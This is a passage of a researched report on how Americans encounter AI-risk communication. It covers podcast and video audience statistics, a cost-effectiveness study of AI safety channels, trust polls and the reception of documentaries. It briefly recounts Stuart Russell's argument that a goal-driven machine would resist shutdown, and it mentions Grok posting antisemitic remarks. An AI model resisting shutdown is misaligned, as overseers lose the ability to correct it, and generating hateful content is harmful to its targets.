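A record share of Americans use podcasts, according to Edison Research's *U.S. Podcast and Online Audio Consumption Reach Record Highs* (2026). In January, 58% of people aged 12 and over had listened to or watched a podcast in the past month, and 45% had in the past week. The monthly figure was 64% for those aged 12 to 34, 68% for those 35 to 54, and 44% for those 55 and over, according to RAIN News. In a typical week, 26% of Americans both watch and listen to podcasts, 13% only listen, and 6% only watch, as PPC Land reports from the same survey.

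The audience may no longer be growing. Sounds Profitable (2026), a trade association for the podcast industry, surveyed 5,473 adults and found that 55% had used a podcast in the past month, about the same as in 2024. About a third of podcast users said they had started within the past year. If that is right, a similar number must have stopped, though some people may have forgotten when they started.

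Pew Research Center's figure is lower, although it covers a year rather than Edison's month and so should be higher. *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet* (Coleman, 2025) reports that in August 2025, 54% of adults said they had listened to a podcast in the past 12 months. Pew's figure is probably lower partly because Pew asked only about listening, while Edison also counted watching. Pew's sample is also more reliable, because only about half of Edison's 2,050 respondents came from a probability panel.

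Pew's surveys are the best source on the age and party of audiences. The table combines Coleman's podcast figures with Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025) and *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026). *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) provides the figures for TikTok's age groups. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Share of US adults who... | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Rep. | Dem. |
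| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| get news from podcasts at least sometimes (2025) | 32% | 39% | 39% | 29% | 18% | 33% | 32% |
| regularly get news on YouTube (2026) | 34% | 39% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 35% | 36% |
| regularly get news on TikTok (2026) | 20% | 39% | 25% | 11% | 4% | 15% | 22% |
| regularly get news from influencers (2025) | 21% | 38% | 23% | 16% | 8% | 21% | 22% |

Age makes much more difference than party, except on TikTok, where both matter. Republicans and Democrats get news from podcasts about equally often, but among those who do, 31% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats trust it more than news from other sources.

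The 21% for influencers probably understates how many people hear about public affairs from individual creators. Pew defined news influencers as people with a large following who often post about news, politics or social issues, which would leave out a comedian who interviews an AI researcher once a year.

YouTube has by far the largest potential audience, since 84% of Americans aged 12 and over use it every month. Most of them don't regularly get news there, so a video about AI competes with music, sport and everything else on the site. These figures don't show how many people heard about AI risk in a podcast or video.

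### How an episode finds its audience

Podcast subscribers get every new episode regardless of its topic, so an episode about AI on a general-interest show can reach people who would never have looked for one. But the typical monthly podcast user regularly follows only two or three shows, according to Sounds Profitable. The share of podcast users who rely mainly on an app built around subscriptions has also fallen, from 19% to 15% in a year, while 40% rely mainly on YouTube.

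YouTube and TikTok recommend videos based partly on what each person has watched before. Many people find news this way without looking for it. In a Pew survey from December 2025, 49% of adults said they mostly get news by chance, up from 39% in 2019, according to *More Americans getting news by chance rather than seeking it out* (2026). Among people who regularly get news from influencers, 69% mostly happen to come across it, as do 77% of those under 30. Recommendations can introduce people to a subject, but they also tend to show more AI videos to people who already watch them.

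Search works differently, because people have to know what they are looking for. Reed (2026) found in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that seven in ten adults at least sometimes use search engines for news, often to follow up a story or check its accuracy. An explanatory video made years ago could therefore gain viewers when AI is suddenly in the news, as it was after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

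Creators also make short clips from long interviews. Michael Trazzi, who runs a channel about AI called The Inside View, posts such clips on TikTok. He gave figures for his most popular one in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a study of what it costs to get people to watch videos about AI. The clip had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 viewers, or 15.5%, watched to the end, and 11,000 followed his account. The new followers were less than 1% of all viewers, and even if all of them had watched the whole clip, at most about 5% of those who finished it followed him. One commenter thought short clips might still be valuable because watching one leads the platform to recommend other videos about AI. The follower count doesn't capture that effect, and nobody in the discussion had measured it.

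Guests can reach several audiences by giving similar interviews on different shows, as Coxon did in September 2026. Since most people follow few podcasts, a guest who appears on ten unrelated shows probably reaches mostly different people each time. But ten shows about AI may share many listeners, so adding up their downloads would count those listeners more than once. Hosts also sometimes share recordings, as when Trazzi's interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans appeared on another AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution.

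Finally, creators can pay for views. Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), estimated that advertising a video on YouTube costs about three cents per 15-second view, or a dollar for about eight minutes of viewing. Trazzi said that some AI podcasts had inflated their view counts with advertising, and suggested checking the number of likes. An episode with 20,000 views and 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than he would expect without advertising. Austin Chen, who worked on the study with Abramovitch, replied that paying to distribute a video is as reasonable as paying to make one, but agreed that viewers who come from advertisements are usually less engaged.

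### What a view, a download and watch time count

A download is a request for an episode's audio file. Podcast apps can download new episodes automatically, so some are never played. A view is a play of a video, and each platform decides how much of the video someone has to watch before it counts. On a feed of short clips, a video that starts playing while someone scrolls past may count as a view. Watch time is the total number of minutes people spent watching. It is more informative than downloads or views, but 1,000 minutes could come from ten people who watched for 100 minutes each or 1,000 people who watched for one minute each.

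None of these is a count of people. As with posts on X, one person may add several views, and two people watching together add only one. Sounds Profitable found that 40% of podcast users at least occasionally listen or watch with others.

Videos with the same number of views can also be watched for very different lengths of time. Trazzi said that viewers watched, on average, about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but 12% of his most popular podcasts. That is just under five minutes of the video and about 14 minutes of a two-hour podcast. If a guest saves the main argument for the second hour, most viewers will have stopped watching by then.

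Platforms normally report worldwide totals. Trazzi said 33% of his TikTok audience was in the United States. If that was true of the clip with 1.4 million views, about 460,000 views were American. Even if each view came from a different person, the clip reached only about one in 600 Americans aged 12 and over. A channel whose viewers are mostly in India or Britain could have the same total and hardly any American audience.

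American and worldwide figures often appear side by side. In a post for advertisers, YouTube cites a survey of American podcast listeners for one claim and its own worldwide data for another. EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach* summarises the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, in which about 27% of respondents worldwide got news from independent creators each week. Pew's lower figure for Americans, 21%, doesn't show that they rely on creators less than other people do, because Pew asked what people do "regularly" and used its own definition of an influencer.

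### The cost of a minute of attention

Abramovitch and Chen published their study in September 2025. Both are involved with Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, including videos about AI safety. They wanted to compare channels in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health programmes, by how much good each does per dollar. They started with the viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person, and weighted it by three judgements of quality:

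quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

The score is the result divided by the cost of the videos. Abramovitch used creators' own figures for watch time when they supplied them, and otherwise assumed that viewers watched a third of each video. The costs included creators' unpaid work, valued at what they could have earned elsewhere. He subtracted income from advertising and sponsors from the costs, which reduced The Cognitive Revolution's costs from $750,000 to $250,000 and tripled its score.

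Audience quality is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population, and higher for people who have more influence or money or are at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity combines how important a message is with how well the video conveys it. It is 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety. If someone values two minutes of another video as much as one minute of a Miles video, the other video scores 0.5. Alignment runs from 1 for the message the evaluator most wants people to hear to −1 for its opposite. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible might get −1 from Abramovitch and 1 from someone who agrees with it. None of the weights directly measures whether a video is factually correct.

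A commenter applied the first part of the formula to *Writing Doom* (2024), a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligence. It had 507,000 views, and the commenter assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ $20,000 = 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

The $20,000 was a prize the film had won, and the commenter didn't know whether it covered Shepherd's costs and time. If the true cost was $40,000, the result would be 114.

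Abramovitch added the film to his spreadsheet but hadn't yet given it quality weights, and its score would depend heavily on them. Among other channels, he gave Miles's a combined weight of 12, The Cognitive Revolution 2.4 and Trazzi's TikTok clips 0.1. The film would score about 2,740 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar with Miles's weight, 550 with The Cognitive Revolution's and 23 with that of Trazzi's clips.

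In the ranking, AI Species (a YouTube channel by Drew Spartz) and The Cognitive Revolution were among the most cost-effective. Well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes also did well, and Abramovitch wrote that neither long podcasts nor short clips produced the best results. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, ranked eighth with or without the quality weights. It had the most views but spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. Doom Debates, a debate show, ranked third from bottom.

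Abramovitch estimated that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. He calculated that a Super Bowl advertisement buys about eight viewer-minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American audience counts three times as much as a worldwide one. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy ten. The comparison somewhat favors the channels, because he gave most of their audiences a weight higher than three. But even without weights, *Writing Doom* produced far more viewer-minutes per dollar than either alternative, unless it cost many times more than $20,000.

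### Objections to the method

The main objection was that the study measures attention, while its authors care about what attention leads to. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another, who makes interactive training videos, thought the study had measured the cost of views rather than effectiveness, and pointed out that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their behaviour.

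Abramovitch agreed that he really wants to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government. He called viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy for engagement, and said he would give more weight to articles and books because reading takes more effort. He also argued that the time people spend on a subject should matter, because they often need one to three years of engagement with it to make a major career change.

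That is a reasonable case for using watch time when nothing better is available, but it doesn't show that videos with more watch time lead to more action, and an example from Trazzi suggests that they may not. A video by the channel Siliconversations asked viewers to email their political representatives, and its 80,000 views led to about 2,000 emails. A Rational Animations video made with the campaign group ControlAI had many more views but led to far fewer emails. Trazzi attributed the difference to the first video being entirely about sending emails. The comparison is also incomplete, since emails are only one possible result of a video, and many senders may already have been worried about AI.

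Other critics objected to treating every minute as equally valuable. Under the formula, 4 million people watching for an hour (240 million viewer-minutes) count for more than 100 million people watching for two minutes (200 million). A commenter preferred the larger audience, because a good video makes its most important points first. Abramovitch said he wasn't sure, but would choose the hour-long viewing if 5 or 6 million people watched. He thought later minutes were worth only slightly less than earlier ones.

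The ranking depends heavily on this choice. When another commenter ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217. AI in Context, a channel run by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, had 36, and Miles's channel had seven. Counting views probably overrates short clips, since many viewers leave within seconds, but counting viewer-minutes overrates long videos if the first few minutes matter most. For public opinion, the better measure depends on the campaign's goal. A short clip may be enough to tell people that a risk exists, but few clips are long enough to explain why an AI system might resist being switched off.

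Spartz defended longer videos by saying that views of short videos earn 10 to 100 times less from advertisers than views of long ones, which he took as evidence that creators of short videos have less influence over viewers. But by his own figures, he earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one, so the longer video earned less than half as much per minute of length. Advertisers are also paying for the chance to sell something, and the audience they value most isn't necessarily the best one for a warning about AI.

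The weights drew the most detailed criticism. Trazzi's clips had about 4.15 million viewer-minutes and, by Abramovitch's accounting, cost $26,000, or 160 viewer-minutes per dollar. With Abramovitch's combined weight of 0.1, they score 16. Trazzi proposed 3 for audience quality, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1. With these weights the clips score about 160, which he argued puts them among the good channels. He had an obvious interest in a higher score, but he supported it with data, including the share of his audience over 35 (61%). He had also halved his first fidelity estimate after another commenter doubted that anything on TikTok deserved 0.9.

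Abramovitch replied that he had encouraged people to enter their own weights in the spreadsheet he had made public. Chen expected people to disagree about quality, but said the two of them were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of a quality-adjusted viewer-minute. Trazzi's example shows that changing the weights can change the rankings too.

Miles's high weight for audience quality came partly from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name their favourite AI safety creators, and everyone mentioned Miles first. He met most of them at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a social event, and he acknowledged that this skewed the sample towards people in the city who were interested in AI safety. Their opinions are useful for finding videos that might recruit researchers, which was one of his aims, but much less useful for measuring what reaches the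 American public. That measure should count all American viewers equally and exclude viewers in other countries.

Some of the data were also wrong or uncertain. Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but Trazzi found that this was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel and that the podcast had only about 1 million. Miles said the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15 because it overstated his funding and left out his popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile. Part of that gap arose because Miles counted about $300,000 in grants, while Abramovitch's estimate of $1 million was meant to include unpaid work. Chen said they had chosen to publish early and correct mistakes in public because they had little time for the project.

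The study also can't show what a new channel would achieve. A commenter noted that it left out channels that had failed or never found an audience, so its averages are too optimistic for someone starting out. The host of Doom Debates objected, conversely, that young shows with high early costs might grow much larger later. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would have a reason to predict it.

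Abramovitch and Chen disagreed about whether to include Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer popular in the technology industry. Chen wanted to include him because influential people watch his show. Abramovitch left him out because few of his videos were about AI safety and nobody in the informal survey had named him. The same rule would exclude most comedians and general-interest hosts who occasionally discuss AI. They may reach many people who would never choose a channel about AI, and the experiment by Chmel and colleagues suggests they could be persuasive too.

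## Who explains AI to the general public, and whom do people trust?

No national survey seems to have identified a person whom Americans widely trust to explain AI. Pollsters have measured how well known and well liked some public figures are, and how much people trust groups such as scientists or company leaders. These polls are only indirect evidence of whose account of AI people would believe.

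### Ratings of well-known people

The table shows how Americans rate six people who work in science, media or AI. Bill Nye's ratings come from YouGov's *Bill Nye*, an undated page in its tracker of public figures. Ratings for the three media figures come from YouGov's *Favorability of Media Figures* (2026), a survey of 1,139 adult citizens that ended on 1 March. Ratings for the two AI company heads come from one survey of 2,000 adults on 21–23 April, reported in Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026). The last column combines people who had no opinion, were neutral or didn't know the person.

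| Person | Known for | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bill Nye | Science television | 59% | 12% | 29% |
| Anderson Cooper | Television news | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| Joe Rogan | Podcast interviews | 38% | 35% | 26% |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | 18% | 28% | 55% |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | 12% | 13% | 74% |
| Bari Weiss | Journalism | 11% | 24% | 66% |

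Nye, an engineer who presented a children's science programme in the 1990s, is by far the best liked. YouGov's *Neil deGrasse Tyson*, also undated, puts the astrophysicist's popularity at 49%. Opinion of Rogan is split about evenly, and the three-point gap could easily be chance in a sample of that size.

None of these ratings is about AI. Someone can like Nye because of a childhood science lesson but not care what he thinks about superintelligence, or dislike Rogan's politics and still believe a computer scientist who appears on his show.

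Half of adults weren't familiar with Amodei in April, and 31% weren't familiar with Altman. Amodei may be better known since September, when the president attacked him by name. Academic researchers and YouTubers who specialise in AI are presumably less well known than the heads of the largest AI companies, so most people would answer "don't know" if a national poll asked about them.

Recognition is even lower when people have to come up with a name themselves. In a 2021 survey, 72% of Americans couldn't name a living scientist, according to Science News. Among those who could, the most common answer was Anthony Fauci, then a senior government health official, followed by Tyson and Nye. In YouGov's tracker, 87% of Americans recognise Nye's name when they see it, but most evidently don't think of him unprompted.

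A YouGov survey of 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026 came closer to comparing public figures with AI. It asked whether AI was better or worse at thinking than the respondent and 13 other people. Tyson was the only one whom more respondents rated above AI (27%) than below it (23%), a difference within the margin of error. More respondents rated themselves below AI than above it. But the question was about intelligence, and a person can think Tyson is brilliant without trusting him on subjects outside astrophysics.

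Small communities have clear favourites, such as Robert Miles in Marcus Abramovitch's informal survey, but most other Americans may never have heard of these communicators.

### Trust in groups

Americans trust scientists far more than the people who run AI companies. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in those leaders, including 45% who had none. Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

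The next table shows that result alongside Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026), which surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025. Pew asked how much confidence people had in each group to act in the public's best interests, and the table combines the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount".

| Group | Share with trust or confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Scientists | 77% |
| Religious leaders | 56% |
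| Journalists | 47% |
| Business leaders | 36% |
| Elected officials | 28% |
| Leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac) | 24% |

Quinnipiac and Pew asked different questions, but the difference probably favours AI leaders. Quinnipiac's second-highest answer was "some" trust, which is weaker than Pew's "a fair amount" of confidence.

Confidence in journalists depends heavily on party. In a Pew Research Center survey two months later, 61% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, compared with 43% overall. A warning about AI that reaches people mainly through newspapers and network news therefore starts at a disadvantage with Republicans.

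Trust in government information is also limited. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies, and that trust in federal information on a range of major issues has fallen since 2024.

Pew's 77% probably overstates trust in scientists who work on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that people regarded AI science and AI scientists more negatively than climate science or science as a whole. Few respondents asked about "scientists" are likely to think of someone who trains chatbots for a company.

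Two surveys asked specifically about AI. One, reported in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), was an online poll by Morning Consult in late May. Independent scientists were the most trusted to make decisions about AI, with 54% trusting them a lot or some. The general public came next at 47%, then state governments at 41% and Congress at 36%. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all.

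The other survey, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. University AI researchers and international bodies ranked highest, followed by AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts the combined share for researchers and international bodies at 69%.

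Both sponsors have interests in the subject. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, while the Washington AI Network presented its results at a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. These interests could bias the polls in different directions, but both polls ranked independent researchers above company leaders, which makes the ranking more credible than if it came from one poll alone.

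Despite public distrust of company leaders, only 34% of people in the Washington AI Network poll said they would trust their member of Congress's judgement on AI regulation more than that of an AI company's chief executive. Another 26% chose the chief executive, and 40% weren't sure. Among people who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose their member of Congress, though their trust could be either a cause or a result of their heavy use.

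People also seem to judge AI executives as a group. Common Dreams (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 distrusted the heads of seven technology companies, including Altman and Amodei. Since many adults didn't know who Amodei was in April, some of those respondents were probably judging him by his job. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks the AI industry tenth for distrust among 198 categories of business that Morning Consult tracks, after adjusting for how well known each category is.

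About one in five respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, 30% among those very concerned about its long-term impact, and 26% among the quarter of respondents who did best on a quiz about what AI can do. So the people most worried about AI are also among the hardest to reassure or advise, and knowing more about the technology doesn't seem to reduce the distrust.

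### Where people hear about AI

Americans usually hear about AI from people other than those they trust most. In the same survey, the top sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news media and science communicators. Science communicators were most popular among high scorers on the quiz. This may be because they teach well, or because better-informed people are more likely to seek them out.

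Only 45% of American adults describe research scientists as good communicators, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2025), which is partly why university researchers need intermediaries. An interviewer or video presenter can make a researcher's argument easier to understand, but the audience also has to trust the presenter to choose the right researchers and represent them fairly.

On average, people don't have great confidence in independent creators. In February, the Media Insight Project (2026) asked 2,101 teenagers and adults how much confidence they had in news and information from several kinds of source. The American Press Institute's *While average confidence in news sources remains low* reports that local news ranked first, then national news, then influencers and independent creators, and AI chatbots last. Among people who use each source, confidence in all four was similar. Because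 the overall average includes people who never listen to a given podcast, it is a poor guide to how much regular listeners trust a host such as Rogan.

Friends and relatives have an advantage over all of these. In the Washington AI Network poll, 61% of respondents chose to trust close friends and family over AI, while 16% chose AI. Similarly, 63% chose doctors over AI, but only 45% chose Congress, with 24% choosing AI. This fits the two-step flow theory's original emphasis on friends and neighbours.

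### General science communicators

General science communicators cover AI as one subject among many. Hank Green, best known for the educational channels *SciShow* and *Crash Course*, makes videos on subjects including cancer treatment and geology. His channels had more than 30 million subscribers in January 2025, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. That total is worldwide and counts some people more than once. In 2025 Green interviewed Nate Soares, a researcher who argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

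Kurzgesagt, a German studio that makes animated science videos, has more than 20 million YouTube subscribers worldwide. Its 2024 video *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* presented superintelligence as something that could solve many of humanity's problems or escape human control. Neil deGrasse Tyson hosts the podcast *StarTalk*, which mixes astronomy with comedy and interviews.

Viewers who trust these communicators on other subjects may trust them on AI too. Whether that trust is justified depends on how well the communicator has checked the claims, because someone who is good at explaining black holes or vaccines doesn't necessarily understand machine learning.

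### Senior scientists as guests

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell reach the public mainly through other people's programmes. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks, and Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within about 30 years. Bengio has led the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review supported by about 30 governments.

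Russell, who co-wrote a standard university textbook on AI, makes the argument that is easiest to explain of the three. He argues that a very capable machine with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. It would have this reason even if nobody told it to value its own survival. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence that it was doing something wrong, so it would have a reason to let the person switch it off.

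Eminent scientists disagree about the danger, however. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. A listener who hears only Hinton or only LeCun could wrongly conclude that all the leading experts share his view. Their awards are good evidence that all three scientists understand how neural networks learn, but weaker evidence that they can predict how AI companies, governments and future systems will behave, which any estimate of extinction risk has to take into account.

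### General interviewers

General-interest interviewers give these scientists an audience. Rogan, a comedian, has interviewed Altman and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, as well as Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity. Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur, has interviewed Hinton, Bengio and Russell in long episodes of *The Diary of a CEO*. His YouTube channel has more than ten million subscribers worldwide, and Rogan's has more. YouTube doesn't publish how many of either channel's subscribers are American.

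Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* interviews fewer celebrities and more officials and researchers. In 2025 he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is as pessimistic about AI as Soares.

Interviewers influence listeners most through their choice of guests. A regular viewer of Bartlett's show may feel that three independent experts have confirmed the danger, but one production team chose all three and could have found reassuring guests instead. The choice needn't be ideological, since an alarming title may attract more viewers.

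### Specialist channels

Specialist channels have smaller audiences and cover the subject in more depth. Robert Miles explains technical papers and thought experiments, including one about a robot that tries to prevent people from pressing its stop button. Rational Animations turns similar arguments into animated stories. AI in Context makes documentaries, and its first big success, in 2025, dramatised *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which companies race to build superintelligence. Species (listed as AI Species in Abramovitch's study) covers recent incidents and warnings.

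All four treat extinction as a serious possibility, and their makers hope viewers will too. That doesn't make the videos wrong, and Miles in particular has spent years reading the research. But a viewer who wants the best case against that view will usually have to look elsewhere.

### Sceptics

The best-known sceptics disagree with these warnings for different reasons. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, argues that the AI industry is a bubble because its products are too costly and unreliable to justify the investment. If he is right, the main risk is to investors, workers and the economy.

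Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who is better known for his books about concentration, has focused on what AI can do. In a 2025 *New Yorker* article, he asked whether AI might not get much better. Its rapid progress in 2026 is strong evidence against that idea.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, wrote *The AI Con* (2025) and host a podcast that mocks exaggerated claims about AI. They object to the term "artificial intelligence" because they think it makes text-producing software sound like a mind. They want the public to focus instead on surveillance, poor working conditions and the replacement of human services with inferior automated ones. Those complaints can still hold as AI models improve, and some could become more pressing.

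Credentials won't settle these disputes for a general audience, since a Georgetown computer scientist and a Turing Award winner both have them. Listeners could instead compare each person's earlier predictions with what happened, but few hosts ask their guests to make that comparison.

### The dispute over Hank Green

In August 2026, some of Green's viewers suspected that AI had written part of one of his videos. They pointed to the line "I appreciate the pushback", which they thought sounded like a chatbot. Green apologised on X but said the line was his own, according to Randolph's *Scientific American* article, *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*.

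The complaint made him look at how he worked, though, and he acknowledged that he had relied heavily on ChatGPT to research his scripts. On Reddit he called his relationship with the tool "not healthy". He added that he had been working so fast that his own process wasn't clear to him, and that he would make videos more slowly.

So the viewers were wrong about the line but right to suspect that AI had a part in the work. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language software at Carnegie Mellon University, told Randolph that people who rely on AI for writing start to talk like it. If so, a phrase that sounds like a chatbot's is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote it, because the speaker may have picked it up from one.

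Using AI for research is harder for an audience to detect than using it to write, and can matter more. When a chatbot summarises unfamiliar papers for a presenter, it influences which facts the presenter considers important. If the summary leaves out a serious objection, the script will leave it out too, even if the presenter writes every word.

Other communicators disagreed on where the limit should be. Kanta Dihal, who teaches science communication at Imperial College London, thought software was useful for filtering the enormous volume of new research. Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist, uses AI for coding and to understand her audience's interests, but prefers to ask other scientists about fields she doesn't know. Joe Hanson, who hosts *Be Smart* on PBS, has used AI to work through complicated subjects. He called a trusted relationship with the audience "our currency" and thought communicators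 should tell their audiences how they use AI and adjust to the reaction.

Green's case shows that viewers can care about how a presenter works as well as whether the result is correct. Randolph doesn't report any factual errors that ChatGPT introduced into Green's videos, or any measure of how many viewers lost trust in him. Relying on ChatGPT could matter more in videos about AI than in videos about geology, because a presenter who uses it to research the dangers of AI is relying on a product whose maker has a stake in the answer.

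### Reach, likeability, expertise and independence

An explainer's popularity and reliability don't necessarily go together. It helps to consider separately how many people an explainer reaches, how much the public likes them, how well they know the subject, and whether they have a stake in what people conclude.

Rogan is strong on the first and about even on the second. He has a 35% unfavourable rating, so a guest who appears only on his show will miss many people who avoid him. He has no training in AI. His living doesn't depend on any particular conclusion about it, but he is friendly with Musk, who does have a financial stake in the conclusion. Rogan is best seen as a host who gives others a platform, and listeners would do well to judge each guest separately.

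Green also has a very large audience, but nobody has published how much of it is American, and there seems to be no national poll of his popularity. He studied biochemistry and environmental science, and his professional skill is explaining other people's research, so his reliability on AI depends on his sources. No AI company employs him, but the August dispute showed that independence can also depend on working habits, and that a presenter may lose some of it without noticing.

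Hinton has by far the most expertise of the three. As a retired university professor, he is also close to the kind of source Americans say they trust most on AI safety. Since leaving Google, he has had less to gain from the industry's success than its current employees do, although some of his reputation depends on his warning. His weakness is reach, since most of his audience hears him on someone else's programme, where the host decides which of his claims to question and an editor chooses the clip for TikTok.

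## What kinds of content reach people without a technical background?

By December 2025, a half-hour YouTube video narrating an imagined race to build superintelligence had 8.9 million views worldwide. In spring 2026, a feature documentary that interviewed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sold roughly 100,000 tickets in American cinemas. Format explains at most part of this gap, because videos by one team in one style have also drawn audiences of very different sizes. Formats also differ in how much of an argument they have room for.

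### AI in Context's first two videos

AI in Context, a video channel that 80,000 Hours started in 2025, is unusually well documented because its makers disclosed their costs and worldwide audience data that December. Their first video dramatised the *AI 2027* scenario. The second was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler".

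| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct costs | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| Total cost, with staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Time to produce | 9 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Traffic from outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

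The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. It had planned something like a plain news explainer, but the producer came from film and the presenter, Aric Floyd, had been an actor, and the result looked more cinematic. A hired crew shot it in a rented studio over about three days. Writing took three or four weeks and was the main obstacle to making more videos. The team looks for stories it can attach technical points to, and asks outside advisers to check the scripts. After release it kept testing titles and thumbnails (the still images people see before they click), which it considered crucial.

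Dividing hours by views gives an average of just over nine minutes per view for each video. That is a long time for a stranger to spend on AI risk, but most people still left early. If the average view covered 29% of the *AI 2027* video, at most 29% of views can have lasted to the end. Most viewers therefore missed the emotional ending, which the team thought was one reason for the video's success.

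The first video got about 525 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar and the second got about 144, compared with 228 for *Writing Doom*.

The first video had three times as many views as the Grok video, and the presenter, budget and polished look can't explain the gap because they were the same or similar for both. The Grok video even did better on two measures that creators watch closely, the share of people who clicked on it and the share of it they watched. The team guessed that the first video was more novel, had a stronger ending and was easier to share. Direct sharing can't account for much of the gap of 6.2 million views. If the traffic figures are shares of views, people arriving from outside YouTube made up about 356,000 views of the first video and 30,000 of the second, a difference of 326,000. Early sharing may still have mattered if it led YouTube to recommend the video more widely.

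Promotion by trusted people had less effect than one might expect. 80,000 Hours announced the first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people. Even if all of them had watched it once, they would have accounted for only about 6% of its views. Hank Green told his followers to watch the Grok video twice so YouTube would show it to everyone. The team saw no clear jump in views, though many people said they had subscribed because of him.

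The team could count likes, comments and subscriptions, but it had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards. It also wasn't sure what to ask viewers to do. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, a hundredfold range that reflects how uncertain the team was.

The *AI 2027* video also drew complaints about accuracy. One critic objected that viewers might not realise how much the scenario depended on its authors' personal judgement, and that the video implied more agreement among experts than there was. Another said it told a story without making an argument. AI progress in 2026 has made the scenario's early dates look much less extreme than they did when the video was released. The first objection is still fair, because viewers in 2025 needed to know that the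 dates were forecasts and that experts disagreed about them.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* had advantages few YouTube channels could match. One of its two directors, Daniel Roher, had made the Oscar-winning documentary *Navalny*, and its producers included people behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Focus Features, its American distributor, presented it as a father-to-be's quest to understand the world his child will inherit.

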